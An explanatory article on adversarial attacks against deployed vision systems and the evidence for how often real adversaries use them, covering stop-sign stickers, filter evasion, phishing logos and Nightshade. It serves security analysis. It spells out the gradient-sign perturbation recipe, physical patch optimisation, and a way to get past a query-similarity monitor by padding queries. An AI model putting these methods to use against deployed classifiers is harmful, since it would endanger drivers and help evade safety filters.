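# Adversarial attacks on deployed vision systems: how often they occur and what guarantees safety-critical uses need

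## Adversarial inputs and what counts as one occurring in practice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. In computer vision, the input is an image, and the perturbation may be a faint change to every pixel, a printed sticker, or a change to a real object in front of the camera. The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that alterations too small to see could change an image-recognition network's answer.

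A large literature of attacks and defences followed, most of it about models that researchers train and then attack themselves. Two separate questions are how often anything similar happens to a system in use, and what a manufacturer should have to show before such a system drives a car or lands an aircraft. Answering either requires first separating several quite different things that people call "real-world attacks".

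### From camera image to stop sign

Some driver-assistance systems use a camera behind the windshield to read stop signs and show them to the driver or, in some cars, make the car react. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such cameras for at least 13.

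The camera produces a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A neural network processes them in a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A classifier ends in one score per class ("stop", "yield", "speed limit 45") and outputs the class with the highest score. It needs an image already cropped to the sign. A car's camera captures the whole scene, so the car needs a detector, a network that finds objects in the scene and returns a box for each, with a label and a confidence score. The software discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold.

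Software after the detector combines detections from many frames and decides whether to display the sign or slow the car, so missing a sign in one frame can have no effect. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the whole product does, which can differ greatly from success against the detector alone. Wang and colleagues report that commercial sign readers commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack, which makes a real sign go undetected, must then work whenever the camera could detect the sign, while an appearing attack, which produces a sign that is not there, needs to work only once. For surveillance cameras, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that research should examine the whole pipeline rather than the isolated model.

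### How a small change alters the output

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes: for each quantity that one could adjust, it gives how fast the loss rises when that quantity rises a little. In training, those quantities are the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

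x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, J the loss, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The sign of the loss's slope for each pixel value determines whether to brighten or darken it, and every value changes by ε at once. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead changes the values in the direction that lowers the loss for the desired label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this version. Iterative methods take many smaller steps and clip the result so that no value differs from its original by more than ε.

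Goodfellow and colleagues gave a mostly arithmetic explanation of why a tiny change to an image can alter a model's output. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and that the weights have average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows with n even though each input still changes by only ε. With assumed figures of n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255 (one brightness step, on a scale from 0 to 1), the score moves by about 5.9. In a two-class model, that is enough to go from 95% confidence in a stop sign to 95% confidence that there is none. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.015.

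Real networks are not weighted sums, though they behave enough like them for the method to work. On a simple linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a more complex network for handwritten digits the same attack caused errors on 89.4% of images. (The changes in both tests were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.)

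More recent theory suggests that the weakness does not depend on poor training data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step flips the output of an untrained convolutional network with random weights with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step's length is on the order of the image's length as a vector divided by the square root of the number of input values. Their proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and does not extend to a trained sign reader.

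All of this requires the model's weights, which a car maker does not publish. Attackers usually get around this with a transfer attack, in which they compute the perturbation on their own model and hope it also fools the target. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already found that it often does, even when the two networks have different numbers of layers or were trained on different images.

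### Bounded changes, patches and objects

Researchers first studied perturbations of limited size, usually bounded by the ε above. Such a limit is precise and makes robustness certificates possible, which are proofs that no perturbation within a defined set changes the output on a given image. But an attacker has no particular reason to stay within the limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product where an attacker would need the change to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. They also pointed out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change by any of the standard measures.

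Size-bounded perturbations also weaken easily outside the computer. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the first systematic test of whether they still work when photographed. The team computed perturbations for Inception v3, a standard photo classifier, with full access to its weights. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran the cropped photos through the same classifier. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen images. With the fast method and ε = 16 (out of 255), the classifier labelled 79.8% of the clean photos correctly and 36.4% of the altered ones. Finer perturbations survived much less well. One iterative method at ε = 4 cut accuracy to 9.8% on the digital files, but printing and photographing removed nearly all of the effect, with accuracy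 at 75.8% on the altered photos and 76.8% on the clean ones.

That result was mostly due to the method used. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the procedure with a newer phone, and printing again destroyed the plain perturbations. When the attack computation included a model of the printing distortion, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many cases.

An adversarial patch changes only a small area of the image, but the change can be as strong as the attacker likes because it need not be hidden. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a printed sticker to raise the probability of the label "toaster" on average over many images, positions, rotations and sizes. A classifier that was 97% confident of a banana on a table became 99% confident of a toaster when the sticker was placed beside the banana. The patch also had some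 effect on a third-party phone app whose model the team did not have, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

The same averaging works for whole objects. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the best-known case, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost any angle.

The experiment by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* is still the reference point for attacks on road signs. They optimised a perturbation over photographs of a stop sign at varying distances and angles, restricted it to a few areas so that it would pass for graffiti or street art, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They then applied it to a real sign as black and white stickers. From 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, their classifier always labelled the sign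 "speed limit 45". In video from a phone mounted on a car approaching at 20 mph or less, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

Those figures are often cited without their experimental conditions. The team attacked a classifier it had trained itself on 17 types of sign, and the attack used the classifier's weights. The classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. The team cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classification. With a partly random crop instead, the classifier read the sign as "speed limit 45" an average of 70% of the time and got it wrong in some way 90% of the time. No detector had to find the sign, and the phone on the car was only recording. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that real applications often use detectors, and that these are harder to attack than classifiers.

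### Five kinds of evidence

Claims that adversarial examples are, or are not, a practical problem draw on five kinds of evidence. The stop sign shows how they differ.

| Kind of evidence | What it looks like for a stop sign |
|---|---|
| Laboratory attack | Researchers make a classifier or detector of their own misread an altered sign |
| Product test | Researchers drive a production car past an altered sign |
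| Simple trick by a real adversary | Someone covers or defaces a sign, without using a model, so that cars will miss it |
| Optimised perturbation by a real adversary | Someone who wants cars to fail puts up a pattern that a model helped to compute |
| Accident | Wind, dirt or a printed T-shirt produces the same misreading |

A laboratory attack can prove that an adversarial perturbation exists for a given model under stated conditions, and other researchers can repeat it. It is weak evidence that the attack would work on a product. When Wang and colleagues tested published sign attacks on cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method had no effect. Laboratory attacks also provide no evidence of how often people attempt such attacks in practice.

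Product tests close part of that gap. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the sign reader of a car on the road. Such a result shows that the tested version can fail, but it gives no rate for ordinary traffic because the researchers chose the sign, the place and the moment. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which sorts published "real-world" cases, puts attacks by academics on production systems in a separate category because the attack can take place but it is unclear who would want to carry it out.

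People deliberately use simple tricks to evade deployed vision systems. Gilmer and colleagues list spammers who compose images to get past mail filters, and people who crop a pay-per-view broadcast, or re-film it from a television screen, so that copyright software will not match it. These cases do not show that anyone needs gradient-based methods to evade such systems, and a defence against changes of a few brightness steps would be useless against a cropped video. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about roads, where putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes no expertise and works in any light. A bagged sign is hard to classify, because a camera that reports no stop sign has described the image correctly and is wrong only about whether the junction has one. It still belongs in a count of attacks on the car, because the car fails to stop, as it would if the camera had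 misread a visible sign.

Only an optimised perturbation used by a real adversary would show that the threat studied in laboratories occurs in practice. To establish a case, an investigator has to show that the person using it was not running a test and that a model helped to produce the pattern. The second is hard to show. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like vandalism, and a car that misses a sign because of them may leave the same trace as a car that misses it for an ordinary reason. Without a confession, the investigator would want the object itself or the attacker's files. The attacker need not have computed the pattern personally. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a finished patch could be shared online for others to print, and a printed copy is still an optimised perturbation.

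Security researchers have looked for such attackers in other fields. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify one, and that they put the general view as "real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that an intruder has used gradients to evade a network monitor. Evidence from network traffic is a poor guide to attacks on cameras, though, because traffic features constrain one another much more tightly than pixels do.

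Signs blow over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and shops sell shirts with speed limits on them. These accidental inputs are not adversarial examples, because nobody altered them to cause an error, but they matter because they can lead a car to make the same mistakes. A carmaker can estimate how often they occur from ordinary driving, and has to build a car that copes with them in any case. The estimate does not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the junction where a missed sign would do the most harm.

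### How much a clean record proves

Searches and tests often turn up nothing: no misread signs in a trial, or no known attacks in a year of driving. There is a standard way to put a number on that. Suppose that n trials are independent and that each has the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which its chance has dropped to 5%:

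(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, which people round to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended using 3/n when n is above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
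| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

So if a camera reads, say, 1,000 stop signs without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The formula applies to attacks as well. The stickers worked from all 15 positions tested, but the attack could still fail 18% of the time, or even more often, since 15 photographs of one sign are hardly independent.

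The limit is also not an estimate of p, because a camera that never fails would produce the same clean run. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire when they feed into further predictions or decisions. For example, the product of three 95% limits is no longer a 95% limit.

Most misuse of the formula comes from ignoring its assumptions. A camera that films one sign for ten seconds at 30 frames per second (again assumed) collects 300 frames, but they are much closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. Trials on dry roads give no bound on the failure rate in snow. A year without a recorded attack bounds only the rate of attacks that somebody would have noticed and recorded. An adversary also breaks the assumption that p is the same in every trial. Someone who finds a pattern that works can put it up at every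 junction in town, and the thousand clean passes from the month before give no bound on the failure rate after that.

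## Searching for attacks on software that screens images

A search for real attacks should start where attackers have a steady motive and each attempt leaves a file to examine later. Two kinds of software meet both conditions. Social networks use classifiers to find pornography and other banned pictures in users' uploads. Security companies use classifiers to catch phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, by comparing screenshots of web pages with the pages of known brands. People lose money when this software blocks them, and they can usually try again at once.

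Anyone searching such records must narrow millions of files to a few that a person can study. Each filtering step discards some attacks, so the results depend a good deal on the filters used.

### Distorted adverts on Chinese social media

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, looked for pornographic adverts whose makers had distorted them to get past automatic filters. Between March and August 2018 the team copied 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. On Tieba their crawler kept revisiting the newest posts in the 63 most active forums to save images before they were reported and deleted.

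The team wanted the images that standard pornography detectors miss, so they could not use such a detector to search the collection. They built their own tool, Malèna, around the two things an advertiser must leave visible, which are the contact details and enough of the picture to interest a customer. Malèna keeps only images that contain text or a QR code, finds the people in each one, and classifies each person's part of the image separately, so distortion elsewhere in the picture matters less. The team then ran the remaining images through four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 that at least one detector missed, or about one in 930 of the images in the collection.

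Yahoo's model detected 1,728 of the distorted adverts (40%), Baidu's service 1,546 (36%), Google's 1,310 (30%) and Clarifai's 1,242 (29%). The detectors tend to fail on the same images, since 35.6% got past all four and only about 19% would have if the misses had been independent. The miss rates overstate how well distortion works in general, because the team left out any distorted advert that all four detectors caught.

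The count of 4,353 also calls for some caution. On a hand-labelled test set of 250 distorted adverts and 250 other images, Malèna found 85% of the adverts and raised 21 false alarms, so 91% of the images it flagged were adverts. At that false-alarm rate, four million crawled images would have produced about 340,000 false alarms, nearly eighty times the total number of images that the team reported. Either the clean test images were much harder to classify than ordinary posts, or the team removed most of the errors later. The better evidence for the count is that Yuan and colleagues inspected all the adverts by eye and call them confirmed.

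The figure of one in 930 also doesn't measure how often people attempted evasion, because the crawler saw only images that had already appeared on the sites and missed any blocked at upload. Reposts of an image weren't counted separately either, so an advert that 251 accounts posted 4,171 times counts once. The rate also varies greatly with motive. It was about one image in 240 on Weibo, but a smaller check of Twitter found only 6 in 80,000. The team attributed the difference to China's stricter ban on explicit content, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their images.

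The distortions were crude. Nearly half of the images had visible noise, about a third had something covering part of the picture, a quarter were at an angle and a fifth were blurred. Many combined several of these. When the team made similar changes to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, Google's and Yahoo's detectors also did worse on those, although the changes had not been computed to fool either model. Advertisers don't need the nearly invisible perturbations used in most research, because a visibly distorted picture can still attract customers who can make out what it shows.

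Yuan and colleagues also searched the 4,353 images for nearly invisible perturbations that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna had not filtered such images out, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model, whose weights are public. Yahoo's model missed all 200, and Malèna detected 196. The team concluded that the advertisers were probably applying a fixed set of distortions rather than computing them from gradients.

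If the images were independent trials, finding no cases in 4,353 would put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.07%, by the 3/n rule. But they were far from independent, since one campaign accounted for 1,325 of them, and 1,238 of those were variants of the same picture. An advertiser who used gradients would presumably do so for a whole campaign, so the campaign is a more sensible unit. The team identified only 19 campaigns with more than ten images, and finding no cases in 19 gives an upper limit of 15%.

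The search criteria would also have missed two kinds of attack: perturbations computed against Baidu's detector but caught by Google's, and optimised perturbations strong enough to see. The second kind can look like coarse noise, and 2,130 of the images carried noise.

### A month of phishing screenshots

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the usage logs of a commercial phishing detector, which outsiders rarely see. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as recognising logos, comparing the general look of a page and finding login forms. It gives each page a score, and a human analyst looks at the page if the score is inconclusive.

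The team restricted its search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two authors went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after reviewing 4,600 pages. The other pages they reviewed had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo or a background that changes from visit to visit. The authors then sorted the 100 candidates by the phishers' tactics. Some pages combined several tactics, so the counts add up to more than 100.

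| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images at once | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Obscured the login wording | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

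Many of these tactics stop software from reading the text on a page, and phishers have used them for decades. The logs therefore contain images that real adversaries altered to evade image classifiers, with some success. It is harder to tell whether any of them used a model to work out the alterations, and Apruzzese and colleagues state that they cannot rule it out. Inspecting a blurred logo, or a sticker on a stop sign, does not reveal whether a program helped design it. The only sure way to find out would be to ask the phisher, and forensic methods were only beginning to appear.

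Their conclusion that gradient use is unlikely therefore rests on an argument about motive, that attackers have little reason to do more when simple tactics work and take few resources. This inference is reasonable but weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Later authors have tended to drop the hedge. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, cite the study as finding that none of the pages used an existing adversarial attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which deals with malware rather than images, is more careful and says that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to cause harm through a production system.

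A larger problem is that the team searched a queue of pages the detector was uncertain about. This leaves out every page the detector confidently passed as harmless, which is the result an attacker with accurate gradients for the detector would aim for. The search therefore mostly finds attacks that only partly fooled the detector. The study gives a good picture of what ordinary phishers do, but little information about the most skilled ones.

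### Pages that detectors missed altogether

A later study avoids this problem by starting from pages that people had already reported as phishing. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 451,514 such pages from between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran published detectors on the pages, drew 1,000 missed pages at random for each of six detectors, and reviewed all 6,000 by hand. Their sample includes confident misses, which the uncertain queue could not provide.

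Most of what they found was again simple. Phishpedia, one of the detectors, finds the logo on a page and compares it with a stored list. Of the 1,000 pages it missed, 736 had a logo or layout that visibly differed from what the detector expected. On 194 of those pages the logo was just out of date, so the phisher may simply have copied an old page.

On 206 pages, Phishpedia located the logo properly but failed to match it, even though the logo looked right. Phishpedia reports a match at a similarity of 0.83, and 190 of the 206 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that this "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation", with phishers keeping logos convincing to people but below the threshold.

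The evidence for that is thin. Any missed logo has to score below the threshold, and the band from 0.6 to 0.83 is wide enough that many logos could fall in it without an attack. The team also compared the 206 logos with genuine ones on a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. All of them scored below 0.7, and a faint perturbation would normally leave the score much closer to 1, although the team had to guess which genuine logo each phisher had started from. The detectors were also research systems that the team had retrained itself, while phishers in 2022 were presumably trying to get past whatever their victims' browsers and mail providers were running.

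### Looking for the probing instead of the picture

The requests that came before an image may show how someone made it, even if the finished image does not. An attacker without the model's weights can still optimise a perturbation by submitting an image, noting the answer, changing the image slightly and submitting it again. This produces a run of nearly identical images, which is unusual in ordinary use and much easier to recognise than the finished image.

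Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues measured how easily an attack can be detected from its queries. They attacked a small image classifier 100 times with a method that uses only the model's outputs and needed 63 queries on average. They then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. The monitor stopped 76 of the 100 attacks before they succeeded. Attackers can defeat such a monitor by mixing in enough unrelated images, but they then need more queries and have to guess how many previous queries the monitor checks.

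Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users while working at Microsoft. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they report that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model's weights. Someone who searches a log for optimised perturbations should therefore look at failed and repeated submissions, and keep the rejected images as well as the accepted ones. This search would miss a transfer attack in which the attacker submits only the finished image.

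### Why guesswork is usually enough

*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested the current image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and reports that simple transformations still break them. Although this was a test by researchers and not a study of logs, it shows that an advertiser today has little reason to learn a harder method.

Computed perturbations are harder to make than the visible changes phishers already use, but they may not work better. Ji and colleagues put altered logos into copies of real login pages and gave the copies lookalike web addresses. The detector Phishpedia flagged 68% of the copies when the logos were genuine, 59% when they had perturbations computed by standard methods, and 53% when they had visible changes like those phishers make. PhishIntention, a related detector, flagged 24%, 21% and 19% respectively.

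Faint perturbations also have to survive the website's processing of an uploaded file. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) points out that hosting services resize and compress images, which can weaken a perturbation to varying degrees. A sticker over part of the picture survives these changes intact.

Practitioners disagree about the cost of these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that attackers avoid gradients partly because gradients take more computing. But they also quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who says that optimising an adversarial example is less expensive than engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no common watermark by which a defender could recognise them. If he is right, the present record depends on nobody having built and shared such a tool, and that could change much faster than the price of computing.

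### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Facebook's parent company Meta, write that someone who wants to spread a pornographic advert on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The classifier that examines the picture is part of the last layer. Researchers who study evasion mostly assume a single classifier that looks at an image and immediately returns an answer.

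The automation layer checks whether a script is acting in place of a person, even for visitors who have not logged in. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen, because most abuse comes from such accounts. The activity layer checks whether the account behaves like a normal user's in whom it contacts, what mix of actions it takes and how fast it acts. Only the application layer examines the content, using nudity detectors and hate-speech classifiers.

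The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer, but not enough to be blocked, the activity layer may allow it fewer posts. A separate stage then selects the response, which can be a ban, a removed post, a puzzle to prove the user is human, or no immediate action. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer was responsible, and the same picture may be treated differently on another day. Query-based attacks therefore lack the reliable feedback they depend on, and the automation layer is likely to stop the queries anyway.

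A spammer gains little from a perfect attack on the image classifier. In an example with assumed figures, he attempts 1,000 posts, and the automation, access and activity layers stop 970. A crude distortion gets half of the remaining 30 past the classifier, so 15 posts succeed. A perturbation that never fails would raise the total to 30, but so would attempting 2,000 posts with the crude distortion, which requires more accounts but no mathematics. Spammers seem to have reached the same conclusion, as the largest campaign in *Stealthy Porn* used 1,314 accounts to spread its 1,325 images. This makes account-level defences more important. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the adverts.

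The classifier is the main obstacle, however, for a person with a genuine account who wants to post one banned picture, because the other layers detect nothing unusual about him. Facebook's engineers expect most of what reaches the last layer to be small in scale and posted by real users.

A camera that reads stop signs is closer to this second case. An attacker needs no account to put a sticker on a sign, can visit any number of signs, and can buy the car and test patterns in private for as long as he likes. Gradients are of little use to spammers largely because of defences that roads don't have, so it would be a mistake to assume the same for attacks on cars.

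### Glaze and Nightshade

Many artists already use optimised perturbations. Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from a University of Chicago group for people who do not want image generators to learn from their work. Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, explains that Glaze computes minimal changes to a picture so that it looks the same to people but appears to a model to be in a dramatically different art style. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong style. Nightshade is more aggressive and is designed to make the generator associate the artist's style with unrelated things.

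Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). For Glaze, the University of Chicago Magazine quotes the group's leader, Ben Zhao, as saying it had five million downloads in 21 months and later almost seven million. In mid-2025 the University of Cambridge put the combined total for both tools at almost nine million. These figures don't show how many people use the tools, since one artist may download several versions, or how many altered pictures are online.

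These pictures should not be counted as attacks on deployed vision systems, because they are aimed at the training of a future model, whereas evasion targets a model already in use. Artists who use Glaze are also not trying to get anything past a filter. Still, the case supports what Brown and colleagues expected of shared patches. Once a research group had packaged the method and many people had a motive to use it, users did not need to understand the mathematics behind it.

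Packaging a method as a public tool also lets opponents study it. For *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran public protection tools on their own images and used the results to train a model to recognise a tool's perturbation and extract it, so that they could subtract it from the image. LightShed recognised 99.98% of the images that Nightshade had altered and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. It also worked on Glaze and some other tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reported that ordinary image-editing models can also remove such protections, without this special training.

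A carmaker could do the same with a public tool for fooling sign readers by downloading it, generating thousands of examples and training against them. But the carmaker would be in a weaker position than someone who wants to train on an artist's picture, who can wait for a better way to clean it because the artist publishes it only once. Someone who attacks a car acts after the maker has released the software, and keeps the advantage until the next update reaches the cars on the road.

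## Searching for attacks on cameras in the physical world

Attacks on cameras in streets and airfields rarely leave an uploaded file, so a search must rely on news reports, incident databases and regulators' documents. Few of these explain why the software gave the answer it did, but they usually show whether someone meant to deceive a system and whether a deployed system then behaved differently.

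It is harder to tell whether a trick exploited the model or just blocked or replaced the picture. One rough test is whether a person looking at the same picture would have got it right. If they would also have got it wrong, the weakness isn't specific to the model, and a model that resists perturbations would probably not have helped.

| Event | Deliberate? | Exploited the model? | Changed what a system in use did? |
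|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax fraud | Yes | Mostly no: a video replaced the camera picture | Yes, it accepted false identities |
| Obscured number plates | Often | Usually no: people can't read the plate either | Yes, when the reader gets no number |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Yes | Possibly | No public evidence |
| Cones on robotaxis | Yes | No: the cone was real | Yes, the cars stopped |
| Signs and lights that cars misread | No | Yes, by accident | Sometimes |
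| Glare, fog and dust | No | Partly: people also see badly in them | Yes, cars crashed |

### The Chinese tax fraud

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) illustrates the threat with a case from the catalogue, an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition that caused losses of over $77 million.

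The tax platform used face verification, which compares a picture of the user with a stored photograph of the person they claim to be. Such systems often add a liveness check, which asks the user to blink or nod to show that the camera isn't filming a photograph. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* adds that the group made the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, describes how a virtual camera app then presented the generated video to the verification service. Once the service accepted the fraudsters as the victims, the fraudsters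 could issue invoices through the tax system.

This deliberate attack worked on a system in use, but the face matcher arguably gave the right answer, because the video did show the person whose identity the group had taken. The liveness check wrongly accepted the video, and a clerk might have accepted it too. Software helped make the video by animating a still face convincingly. None of these accounts mentions anyone computing a change to fool the tax office's own model, so the case is not evidence of an optimised perturbation.

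The fraud still fits the broad definition of an adversarial example. AVID, a separate database of AI failures, lists it under that term in *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023). Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often people use the methods from the research literature will therefore include this fraud.

The $77 million figure may also be misdescribed. The South China Morning Post gives US$76.2 million as the value of the false invoices. Later accounts describe about the same sum as money the pair "netted" (Biometric Update), money they collected (AVID) or money that was lost (MITRE). An invoice's face value may differ from what a fraudster earns or a tax office loses. The accounts don't independently confirm one another, because Biometric Update traces the story to a single article in a Chinese newspaper, the Xinhua Daily Telegraph.

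*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends fingerprints, in-person registration or a cryptographic key for each user, none of which requires changing the face model. A robustness certificate would not have helped, because the fraudsters supplied an entirely different picture.

The same survey selected eight cases from the ATLAS case studies and some well-known papers, all of which others had presented as real or practical attacks. The tax fraud is the only one of the eight in which criminals deceived a system that relied on a camera. In another, researchers designed a printed patch, worn on a hat, to defeat face recognition. The survey points out that such an obvious sticker may draw attention the wearer wants to avoid, which is a problem wherever people are watching as well as cameras.

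Two other ATLAS cases involving facial recognition were tests rather than crimes. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes one in which staff at the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass a liveness check in a test environment. In the other, a MITRE team carried out a physical attack on a commercial face-identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels that case an exercise.

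### Number plates, bombers and robotaxis

Drivers have a reason to hide their number plates, since cameras read plates to charge tolls and issue fines. Most methods cover the plate or make it hard to photograph, so a person couldn't read the number in the picture either. These methods block the camera without fooling the software. An attack on the model would leave the plate legible to people but make the software miss it or return the wrong characters.

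Florida's law applies the same rule to a pattern computed with a model as to a tinted cover. Since 1 October 2025 it has been a misdemeanour there to put anything on or around a licence plate that interferes with its legibility or with the ability to record its details. The law also forbids the possession and sale of devices for obscuring plates. Prosecutors needn't show how a pattern or cover works, which makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means we can't tell from the number of convictions whether anyone uses optimised patterns.

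Operators of plate readers have one advantage over carmakers in looking for attacks. If another sensor counts passing vehicles, a missed plate leaves a gap in the record, and someone can check the photograph. A missed stop sign may leave no such gap unless the car has a map that shows a sign at that junction. A plate misread as another valid number is harder to notice than a missed one, at least until the wrong driver is billed and complains.

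The tyres on Russian bombers more closely resemble the attacks in the research literature. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the bombers' wings, and an early explanation was that they were meant to protect against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above with tyres on its wings. This matters for missiles that compare a camera picture of the target with a stored one.

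If Moore was right, the tyres were a hiding attack by a real adversary, and the attack exploited the model, because a person would still see a bomber with tyres on it. But she was talking about vision models in general, and there is no public evidence that a missile missed an aircraft because of the tyres. As with the phishers' logos, the layout isn't enough to tell whether anyone used a model to choose it.

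In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of driverless taxis began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped until someone removed the cone. This was a successful system-level attack on a product in service, and it required no knowledge of machine learning.

The cones probably didn't deceive the software, since a cone on a bonnet is a real object in the wrong place and detecting it is not a mistake. The activists exploited the cars' cautious response, which was to stop and wait, where a human driver would have got out and removed the cone. The cars also carried laser scanners and radar, so the stop may not have depended on the cameras at all, and it isn't clear that better image recognition would have prevented it.

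### Signs nobody meant for the car

Cars' vision systems also make mistakes that nobody tried to cause. In 2020 Burger King built an advertising campaign around a video in which a Tesla mistook one of the chain's signs for a stop sign. The following year an owner filmed his Tesla displaying the moon as a yellow traffic light. Neither mistake resulted from an attack, but both show weaknesses in the software, since a person would be unlikely to make either one.

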